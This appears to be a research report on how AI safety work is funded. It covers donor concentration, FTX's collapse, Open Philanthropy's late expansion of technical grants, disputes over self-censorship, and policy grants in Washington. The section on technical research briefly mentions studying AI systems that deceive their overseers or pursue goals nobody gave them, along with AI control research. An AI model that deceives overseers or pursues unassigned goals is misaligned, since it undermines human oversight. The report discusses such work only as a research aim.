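FTX's failure also worsened the fall in cryptocurrency prices, wiping out an estimated $200 billion in value, according to Blockhead (2024). A charity that lost its FTX grant and turned to Tallinn was therefore asking for money from someone whose fortune had probably just shrunk for the same reason.

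If two donors each have a probability *p* of having to stop giving in a particular year, and *ρ* is the correlation between those two events, the probability that both stop is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, this is 1% if the donors are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. A charity that gets half its income from each donor is therefore more than five times as likely to lose all of it in the same year with the correlated donors, even though each donor's chance of stopping is still 10%.

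When only one donor fails, the remaining donors' shares grow even if they give no more than before. Suppose three donors provide 60%, 25% and 15% of a field's money. If the second stops giving, the largest provides 80% of what remains. The largest donor also becomes the obvious place for the failed donor's grantees to apply, so its preferences matter more and its staff have less time for each applicant.

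### Funding from 2023 onwards

The donors' wealth fell together in 2022, but SFF's totals rose in 2023, and Open Philanthropy planned for flat or higher longtermist spending. Both donors had enough capital to keep giving through a bad year, and asset prices soon recovered. Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, and Bitcoin more than doubled.

In August 2023, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to people and projects in this field, warned that it was unusually short of money. Total funding for the field may therefore have dipped in 2023, but a lasting decline is very unlikely, because Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

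FTX's assets recovered too. Fortune (2025) reports that advisers found missing assets, cryptocurrency prices rose and the estate sold its stake in the AI company Anthropic for more than $880 million. The money went to creditors, and the Future Fund never reopened. A donor whose investments fall can resume giving when prices rise, but a bankrupt donor can't, so the replacement test matters more for a donor whose wealth depends on one risky company.

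FTX's exit probably explains only part of Coefficient Giving's later dominance. Coefficient gave 72% of the $566 million that went to AI safety in 2025. If the Future Fund had still been giving $160 million a year, all of it to AI safety, Coefficient's share would have been 56%. If only 15% of the Future Fund's money had gone to AI, as in the first half of 2022, the share would have been 69%. But the Future Fund had hoped to give up to $1 billion a year. At that size it might have become the field's largest donor, and its collapse would have done far more damage.

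## Whether the main funders narrow what is studied

After FTX failed, fewer funders could pay for research that Open Philanthropy had overlooked or rejected. A field can narrow because a dominant funder misjudges which questions matter, or because researchers avoid work they think the funder would dislike. Open Philanthropy has admitted that it misjudged technical AI safety. The best-known evidence that researchers avoid such work comes from a dispute over a 2021 paper that criticised how the field studies existential risk.

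### The slow start in technical research

In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed $46 million to technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to test whether they do. About half went to benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic use some of these benchmarks to assess whether AI could help people mount cyberattacks or create pandemics. Other grants paid for stress tests of existing safety techniques and for research into what happens inside a model.

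The team behind these grants was very small. Before it grew, a commenter on LessWrong counted only two technical grantmakers on Open Philanthropy's website. Ajeya Cotra had managed the grants, but in 2024 chose to spend more of her time tracking AI progress and planning for the possibility that extremely powerful AI arrives within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long technical experience but did not find one, so Peter Favaloro took over late that year.

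In March 2025, Alexander Berger wrote in Open Philanthropy's annual review that its spending on technical AI safety research had been too slow and that his staff were "now playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants. That disappointment had made his staff slow to notice that better AI models had made the research more valuable. When models were weak, researchers could mostly only theorise about an AI system that deceives its overseers, but with more capable models they can look for deception in a real system, try a remedy and measure whether it works. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had also been slow to hire for AI information security, such as preventing the theft of a trained model. Staff had recognised the subject's importance early, but nobody had clear responsibility for it.

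Open Philanthropy responded with a request for proposals in early 2025. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* urged researchers to prepare for AI systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. The request listed priority research directions, and Open Philanthropy at first aimed to distribute at least $40 million within a few months. The team also changed its approval process to make decisions faster. Coefficient Giving later reported that the team had made more than 200 technical grants worth $157 million by the end of the year.

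| Coefficient's commitments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research, $m | 46 | 157 |
| All technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, $m | 168 | 351 |
| Research as a share of the total | 27% | 45% |

The two dollar rows come from different statements, so the categories may not match exactly. If they do, technical research accounts for about 60% of the increase in the total.

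The effect of the delay is hard to estimate. If Open Philanthropy could have spent at its 2025 rate a year earlier, researchers would have had another $111 million in 2024. That is an upper limit, because there were fewer people to hire and weaker models to study then. Berger also said it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out, so whether more money in 2024 would have been well spent is still a matter of judgement.

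### Why a large funder's mistakes matter more

Every funder makes mistakes like this one, but a larger funder's mistakes do more damage. Suppose a subject should receive $100 million, with each funder contributing in proportion to its share of the field's money. If a funder with a 72% share gives only a third of what it should, and nobody makes up the difference, the subject gets $52 million. If a funder with a 20% share makes the same mistake, the subject gets $87 million.

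One smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some technical research alongside governance work and evaluations. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said it was glad the fund had been making independent grants in this area before Open Philanthropy itself expanded. Open Philanthropy used the example to argue that other donors could correct its blind spots.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) was far too small to close the gap between Open Philanthropy's 2024 and 2025 spending. It began in September 2023 and had at one point raised more than $10 million and paid out more than $7 million, according to *JueYan Zhang*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of the fund's manager. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* gives a larger total of more than $30 million raised and lists more than 150 grants. Even if the fund had spent all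 $30 million on technical research in 2024, it would have covered little more than a quarter of the gap. Zhang is also a speculation grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so he might have considered both applications from a researcher who applied to both funds.

AI companies also pay for a lot of technical safety research, so the field depends less on philanthropy than it appears from the grant totals. But a company chooses topics that suit it, and its employees can't easily evaluate its models independently.

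Berger doesn't list Good Ventures' preferences among his reasons for the slow start, and Open Philanthropy eventually found and corrected the mistake itself. But the correction could narrow the field in another way. When the funder with most of the money publishes a detailed list of research directions, researchers have a strong reason to propose something on the list, even if they have a better idea. Berger seems aware of this risk. In his 2026 letter he warned against a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". He described Coefficient's approach to AI as diversified and said it had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

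### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a more basic complaint, which was that the whole field relied on poor methods and an unusual set of moral beliefs. As Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021), most well-known work on existential risk follows a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views:

- Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming something more than human.
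- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do now.

Cremer and Kemp objected that few people hold all three of these views, and that researchers who speak for humanity shouldn't build them into their definitions. They did not try to prove the views false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers helped found the field, defined existential risk to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under his definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would people who died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from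 the question of which futures are worth having.

They also distrusted calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations. If 10 million billion people could live in the future, a low estimate they cite, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people now alive, so almost any measure could seem justified. The probability is often a guess, so the result is less precise than it looks.

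Cremer and Kemp also thought existential-risk researchers assessed risk too narrowly, by concentrating on the hazard and asking whether it could kill everyone. Climate and disaster researchers often also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp gave the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying seems unlikely to cause a global catastrophe directly. But if a war or volcanic eruption stopped it for a long time, temperatures could rise very quickly while people were still dealing with the first disaster.

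They worried most about the harm that responses to existential risk could do. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation, and they feared governments could use such ideas to justify authoritarian rule. They thought the field dismissed bans on dangerous technologies too easily. They also wanted citizens' assemblies to consider policy proposals before researchers took them to governments.

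Some of their evidence is weak. They cite two surveys to show that the moral views are unusual. In one, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, from 2007, covered 760 members of a transhumanist association. Neither survey measured what the public thinks about extinction. They acknowledge that the field needs much more research on this.

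The paper also doesn't establish that donors caused the problem. Cremer and Kemp listed the field's rich supporters and wrote that the techno-utopian view seemed to appeal to them. But Bostrom published two of the founding papers in 2002 and 2003, before Good Ventures existed. Donors did not create his framework, though they could have helped it stay dominant by funding people who shared it. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers and 24 for a rival framework, which shows how dominant his work was in 2021. But the rival framework was only about three years old, and citations don't show who paid for the research.

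### Warnings about money

When the paper came out, Cremer published an account of how colleagues had reacted to the drafts. She and Kemp were on version 28 and had shown the paper to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the argument, while others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

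Part of the conflict was about money. According to Cremer, people in the field, often senior scholars, said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some of them tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp's employers had ties to major funders, so even colleagues with no interest in the paper could worry about their institute's next grant. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded.

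Funders replied quickly and in public. A commenter from Open Philanthropy was glad the authors had published and wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which runs several grant funds connected with effective altruism, said the organisation was interested in funding criticism of popular ideas in the movement. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help people find funding for similar work. The paper had named his forthcoming book as an example of the approach it criticised.

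Other readers cared more about the quality of the paper. One thought it poorly argued because it tried to cover too much. Some reviewers had denied that the techno-utopian approach existed, or said that the community already welcomed criticism. These are ordinary academic disagreements, and a harsh review from someone who thinks the argument is bad isn't evidence of donor pressure.

### A threat, a prediction and self-censorship

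People who discuss this episode often conflate different fears of losing money. The table lists the evidence each claim would need separately from what the authors and their critics reported.

| Claim | What would have to happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A funder, or someone acting for it, says that publication will cost money | None reported, and Open Philanthropy disowned the warnings |
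| Prediction | A colleague expects a funder to react badly | Several private warnings, by the authors' account |
| Self-censorship | Someone drops or softens work because of that expectation | Private messages from people who agreed but would not say so publicly |

The evidence that the warnings were given is fairly strong, because Cremer and Kemp described them soon afterwards, under their own names and at some risk to themselves. Nobody has identified the people who gave the warnings, so outsiders can't ask them what they said or why. Cremer and Kemp also wrote that they didn't know whether the fears were justified.

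A mistaken warning about losing funding can suppress work as effectively as a threat from the funder. A junior researcher who is told by a senior colleague that a paper will end their funding may drop it, even if the funder would have welcomed it. Open Philanthropy's reply would have helped anyone who read it, but the warnings were given privately, to one person at a time. A public promise also can't guarantee how a programme officer will judge a critic's grant application two years later.

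Cremer and Kemp did publish their paper, so the better evidence of self-censorship comes from people who thanked them privately. Many called the paper valuable but said they would not have dared to write it, and some asked not to be named. When critics of effective altruism were asked in a later debate for examples of suppressed work, they replied that a chilling effect leaves few examples to find. They also pointed to several people who said they had kept quiet on particular issues because they feared losing funding or access. The reply is reasonable, but having few examples also makes the size of the effect very hard to estimate.

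A proper test would compare later grants to critics with grants to similar researchers who had stayed quiet. Even then, a critic might have lost funding because the work was weak. A participant in the same debate argued that someone who consistently makes bad arguments should eventually lose funding. Anonymous surveys of grantees would be easier to run and could at least show how many had dropped a project out of fear. Good Ventures' withdrawal from some fields in 2024 has since given grantees more reason to worry about what they study, though it doesn't show that funders punish criticism.

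Cremer and Kemp discussed *Democratising Risk* in February 2023 on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), along with how to make decisions in effective altruism less centralised. They then published it as a 50-page chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024). The warnings did not stop the argument from reaching readers, but that doesn't show whether either author lost a grant because of the paper.

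### Where the grantmakers come from

Research can also become narrow without anyone being afraid, if funders and researchers already agree. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a related argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), which describes overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In such a community, a newcomer could learn which questions count as serious long before applying for a grant. Money would then reinforce shared beliefs, and it would be hard to tell how much each had narrowed the research.

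The backgrounds of grantmakers fit this description. In mid-2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, checked the online profiles of people who made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Only six people had any philanthropic experience outside effective altruism:

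- One had spent ten years as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money.
- Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary non-profits.
- Two had briefly held charity jobs that seemed unrelated to grantmaking.

He had a strong interest in the result, because all five funders had turned his organisation down. He also relied on public profiles, which can be incomplete. But he sent the funders a draft a week before publication and said their corrections did not change his main point. The finding is probably right for AI safety at that time, but it doesn't cover the funders' other programmes. Longview, for instance, employed someone who had spent a decade making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation.

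His explanation of why this matters is stronger than the count. Someone who funds malaria prevention can check whether fewer people get malaria, but someone who funds a paper on AI governance may never learn whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Grantmakers who get so little feedback may favour work that resembles what they used to do. He estimated that their teams had about four people from academic-style research for each person from political advocacy, and thought this tilted grants towards research.

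He recommended hiring from traditional foundations and scoring every application against written criteria. Open Philanthropy already published criteria for AI governance grants but said it judged applications "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from –5 to +5 but had no common guide to what earned a high score. One grantmaker objected that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding many useless meetings if meetings earned points. Written criteria could also narrow research further if the same small group wrote them, because an unusual project might score badly on every item. The main advantage of written criteria is that outsiders could see the group's assumptions and argue with them.

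Experience at a traditional foundation wouldn't necessarily have led to better choices either. When Open Philanthropy began funding this field in 2015, few other philanthropists were involved, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The count may also be out of date, since Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people across all its work in 2026. But the new staff may have backgrounds similar to those of current staff. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that some of the people Coefficient wants to hire are choosing between grantmaking and safety jobs at AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year.

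### Fields that nobody else would fund

Coefficient's best defence is that a small group with unusual beliefs paid for work that others ignored. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. A foundation that waited for broad agreement would probably have started funding this work much later. Open Philanthropy also supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control, and the UK government's AI Security Institute now studies AI control too.

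Berger's favourite example is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In his account, Open Philanthropy first funded the programme's forerunner in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first group under the MATS name had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several groups a year of about 100 people each, accepts 4–7% of applicants and says more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

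The example shows that a concentrated funder can take a chance on a tiny project and keep supporting it as it grows. Other funders could have done the same, but there were few of them in 2019. A $250,000 grant would have been about 14% of what SFF distributed that year.

MATS's effect is harder to judge. The 80% figure comes from the programme itself, and people admitted through such a selective process may already be determined to enter the field. Berger also disclosed that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. More importantly, he picked the example because it succeeded, and it doesn't show how many equally promising student projects Open Philanthropy turned down.

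The defence is also stronger for the early years than for the present. In 2019 the likely alternative to Open Philanthropy's money was often no money. Coefficient now commits about $1 billion a year, and a second funder of similar size could also make early bets, including on ideas that Coefficient's staff find unconvincing. MATS may influence what the field studies, because new researchers tend to learn from their mentors which problems are worth working on. If those mentors depend on the same funder, a programme that began as an unusual bet could train hundreds of people to work on that funder's priorities.

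## Policy organisations in Washington and the question of who pays

Open Philanthropy also paid for AI advice to the US government. Its grants helped create a think tank and a fellowship programme, and expanded the AI work of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the government since the 1940s. These three groups talk directly to the people who write laws, whereas influencing what researchers study may affect laws only years later, if ever.

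### The money and the rules that came with it

The table lists the main grants that Open Philanthropy recommended or Good Ventures paid. Together they come to about $135 million.

| Date | Recipient | $m | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 55.0 | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 8.0 | General support |
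| August 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 38.9 | General support, over three years |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowships | almost 3 | Fellows for 2022 |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | 11.8 | General support |
| 2023 | RAND | 16.0 | Work on risks from advanced AI |
| 2025 | RAND | 2.5 | Emerging technology initiatives |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University* gives the size of the launch grant and CSET's planned initial focus, AI and national security, a subject Open Philanthropy already cared about. The two later grants appear in another Good Ventures record and in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

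Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.9 million, or about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. This fits a 2021 announcement in which CSET expected more than $100 million for that period. CSET has other donors, and the easiest of their grants to check is the Hewlett Foundation's. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $275,000 for one year from October 2024, about 2% of Open Philanthropy's yearly average.

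By 2021 the money had paid for more than 50 full-time staff at CSET and over 120 reports. Dewey Murdick, then the director, said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without worrying about short-term deliverables. CSET's *Funding Policy* promises independent analysis and a research agenda determined by policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas.

Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. The $16 million figure for 2023 comes from a letter that Senator Ted Cruz wrote for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and Open Philanthropy lists the 2025 gift. RAND earns most of its income from government contracts, so these grants were a small part of its budget, though probably a large part of what it could spend on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states in its donor-funded reports that donors have no influence over the findings or recommendations.

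The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had earlier helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that he ran the first fellowships as an Open Philanthropy project because he did not yet have his own charity. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host that wants them. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

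Horizon has depended more on one donor than its list of supporters suggests. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax filings, shows that Good Ventures supplied almost 99% of the institutional grants it lists for 2023. It also lists $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. Moskovitz and Tuna may have provided some or all of that money, since Open Philanthropy used donor-advised funds at the foundation.

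Horizon's written policy is to refuse money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowships. It takes no policy positions and lets the host decide what a fellow works on. According to fundsforNGOs, it also says it accepts no government or corporate money.

### What Politico reported in 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just proposed licences for AI developers, also had such a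 fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Two months later Politico reported that RAND staff had written substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, mostly for section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted that Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had worked together in the White House before joining RAND. Cruz later pointed out that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress a month earlier. The overlap shows how closely RAND and the White House agreed, but officials could also have got the same ideas from other people.

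Critics thought the network gave one donor's view of AI too much weight. They feared that Congress would focus on long-term dangers and neglect rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, objected to licensing in particular, because she expected that only a few large companies could comply. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, repeats her criticism along with the funder's reply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

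Zwetsloot described the relationship as hands-off from the start. He said fellows had worked on subjects as varied as Russian biotechnology and auditing AI tools for equity. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

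These replies make direct control of Horizon seem unlikely, but they do not address the overlap between the three groups. Matheny founded CSET, went on to run RAND and sat on Horizon's advisory board. Two of Horizon's leaders came from CSET, and RAND has recruited Horizon's fellows. A senator's office that took on a Horizon fellow, read a CSET report and called RAND for a second opinion could believe it had consulted three independent sources. If all three recommended limits on chip exports, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among sources that really were independent.

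Whether this influence was undue depends partly on who else was trying to persuade the same officials. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND and Horizon, plus its average annual funding for CSET, total about $42 million. The comparison is rough because the companies lobbied on many subjects and some of the grants covered several years, but it suggests that one couple's giving was a major influence on Washington's discussion of AI. Zwetsloot's best answer is that the government lacks independent expertise and would rely even more on the companies without such programmes.

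Some effective altruists had nearly the opposite worry. A commenter on the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because it might reduce their influence. If she is right, the main funders may have made the policy debate too favourable to AI companies by leaving out the groups that wanted the strictest rules.

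### Whether the donor steered the work

None of these reports includes an instruction from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz or Tuna about what a study should conclude or where a fellow should work. The best-documented case of influence inside the government comes from records that the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that many effective altruists support.

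Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The records support part of his defence. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donor did not pay for his time in the White House. The case against Horizon is stronger on this point, because Horizon itself funds its fellows' placements.

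The Washington Examiner accepted that ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions. It added that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which can still give wealthy people's preferences more weight in policy debates. Open Philanthropy probably had most of its influence this way. It chose the subject for a new think tank and backed a director whose interests matched its own, so it had little reason to interfere afterwards. Rules about intellectual independence don't prevent this kind of influence, because a think tank's researchers can all be free to write what they believe while the donor decides which researchers have jobs.

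Proof of steering would have to be more specific, such as a grant agreement that let the funder approve topics, drafts or appointments, messages in which the funder objected to a finding that the authors then changed, or a refusal to renew a grant after an unwelcome report. Cruz asked RAND for some useful evidence, including the names of everyone who had worked on the executive order and everyone at RAND whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. The answers could have shown whether people paid by other organisations wrote the disputed provisions, but not whether a donor had told them what to write.

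Researchers could also compare CSET's recommendations on chips with those of similar security think tanks that took no money from Open Philanthropy. A consistent difference would show that the funding was associated with a particular view, but not whether Open Philanthropy shaped that view or funded people who already held it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see a think tank's views change after it received the money, and CSET has no earlier record because it was founded with that money.

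The terms of CSET's grants make routine interference less likely. The first grant covered five years, and the later ones were for general support, so the funder had few occasions to demand changes. The pressure would have been greatest as the funding announced in 2021 neared its planned end in 2025, because a director seeking a renewal of that size would have had very few other funders to ask.

### Attacks from both parties' supporters

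Groups that share a donor also face opposition from that donor's opponents. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) attacked the think tanks from the left, accusing them of using the Biden White House to push a hawkish policy on China. Seven months later, Cruz attacked from the right, telling RAND that the executive order would let the government control speech and protect powerful AI companies from competition.

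Cruz's letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is wrong, since most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but there were financial ties to both companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic could use these ties alone against every policy group Open Philanthropy funded.

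The dispute continued over export controls after Biden left office. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. His description fits Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI better than Banks's bill, which would restrict the industry's own sales.

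Fellows can remain influential after Horizon stops paying them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship at the time of writing had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon regards this as a success because the government needs the expertise permanently. Its critics see it as a way for one donor's money to have a lasting effect on congressional staff.

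#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to seek information about its critics' funders. It subpoenaed several non-profits that had opposed or questioned its plans to restructure, including The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, denied that Musk funded the group and said OpenAI had also demanded messages about a California AI safety bill.

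Subpoenas like these are expensive for small organisations even if they have nothing to hide, and they may discourage donors who want privacy. Encode's position was a little easier because SFF had publicly named Tallinn as the source of its grant to Encode. One public grant doesn't prove that an organisation has no other donors, but it makes accusations of secret funding less convincing.

#### Industry money in elections

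The AI industry has also put money into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, had raised $140 million to influence the 2026 midterm elections, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Its backers include executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That is slightly more than the combined total of the grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon in the table above, which cover seven years.

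Charities can't respond in kind, because US law forbids them to support or oppose candidates. They can advise members of Congress, but they can't defend one whose vote on an AI bill attracts a multimillion-dollar campaign. That philanthropic donors dominate AI policy research therefore doesn't mean they dominate AI policy, and the critics' case against Open Philanthropy was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now.

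### Why a dollar from one donor may be worth less than another's

Coefficient Giving partly agrees that its grantees need other funders. In October 2025 it argued that one donor's money is less interchangeable with another's in policy work than in causes such as delivering direct services. A malaria charity's bed nets work equally well whoever pays for them, but a policy group has to persuade people, and some of them will judge its advice by its donors.

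Suppose a group has $1 million a year and 40 congressional offices that take it seriously. Another $1 million would let it do twice as much work, but if the new donor's name made 20 of those offices stop listening, the group might gain nothing. A smaller grant from a donor all 40 offices trusted would then be worth more.

Coefficient therefore thinks right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. Moskovitz is an awkward donor for a conservative group because he promised $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump in 2016, and Good Ventures limits what it will fund on the right. Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own gifts in this field instead of pooling their money. It has also occasionally offered to match outside donations dollar for dollar, to encourage grantees to find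 more donors.

Following this argument could make a group more persuasive, but it would do less to spread decisions among funders. If Coefficient advises ten donors and all of them follow its recommendations, one adviser has still chosen every recipient. Opponents who discovered the arrangement might trust the groups even less. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced the funding of a new think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, through Rethink Priorities to Open Philanthropy.

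### The political range of SFF's grants

In its 2025 round, SFF recommended grants to policy groups with very different allies, and Tallinn paid for all of them. The last column gives the share that came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track.

| Recipient | Description | Recommended | Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and advocacy | $1,635,000 | 36% |
| RAND's technology and security centre | Research for government | $1,022,000 | 73% |
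| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-of-centre think tank | $777,000 | 46% |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Think tank with links to effective altruism | $572,000 | 94% |
| Encode | Youth-founded advocacy group | $516,000 | 98% |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Work on democratic control of AI | $195,000 | 0% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures show that a donor worried about AI can support a conservative think tank without limiting himself to conservative groups. The Foundation for American Innovation had fairly broad support, including $402,000 from the Main Track. Encode and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received almost all of their money from the fund through the Freedom Track, while the AI & Democracy Foundation received all of its money from the fund through the Fairness Track.

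Tallinn is probably a less awkward funder for conservative groups than Moskovitz, because he isn't known as a donor to the Democrats. He also fits Coefficient's advice about Europe. The same round recommended $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and $311,000 for SaferAI in France, and both could name an Estonian as their funder. But in Washington, an opponent could object to a foreign billionaire paying for advice on American law. If that attack succeeded, the Foundation for American Innovation and Encode would both face it at the same time, whatever their political differences.

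A group can also have politically varied donors and still depend on one of them. Horizon's early supporters included the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a well-known conservative donor. His support may have reassured Republican offices, but it would not have kept the fellowships going if Good Ventures had withdrawn its funding in 2023.

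## Organisations that assess AI companies and donors who own shares in them

Some of these donors' grantees assess AI companies by testing their models, reviewing their safety reports or grading their policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies they assess most often. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic when it was a small start-up, so they may gain or lose from the results of assessments they help to fund.

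### What the donors own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He doesn't seem to have disclosed how much of that was his own money or how many shares he still holds. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle to reinvest the returns.

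That stake could now be worth billions. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, according to Fortune (2026). If the stake was worth $500 million in March 2025 and grew in proportion, it would now be worth $7.8 billion, more than the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, by The Next Web's count. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has issued new shares since March 2025 and the $500 million may reflect a later price.

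Moskovitz and Tuna presumably can't spend the gains on themselves now that a non-profit vehicle owns the shares, but their philanthropy still has more to give when Anthropic does well. The Next Web warned of a wider risk that, as more of the field's money comes from AI shares, a fall in their price could shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the checks were most needed.

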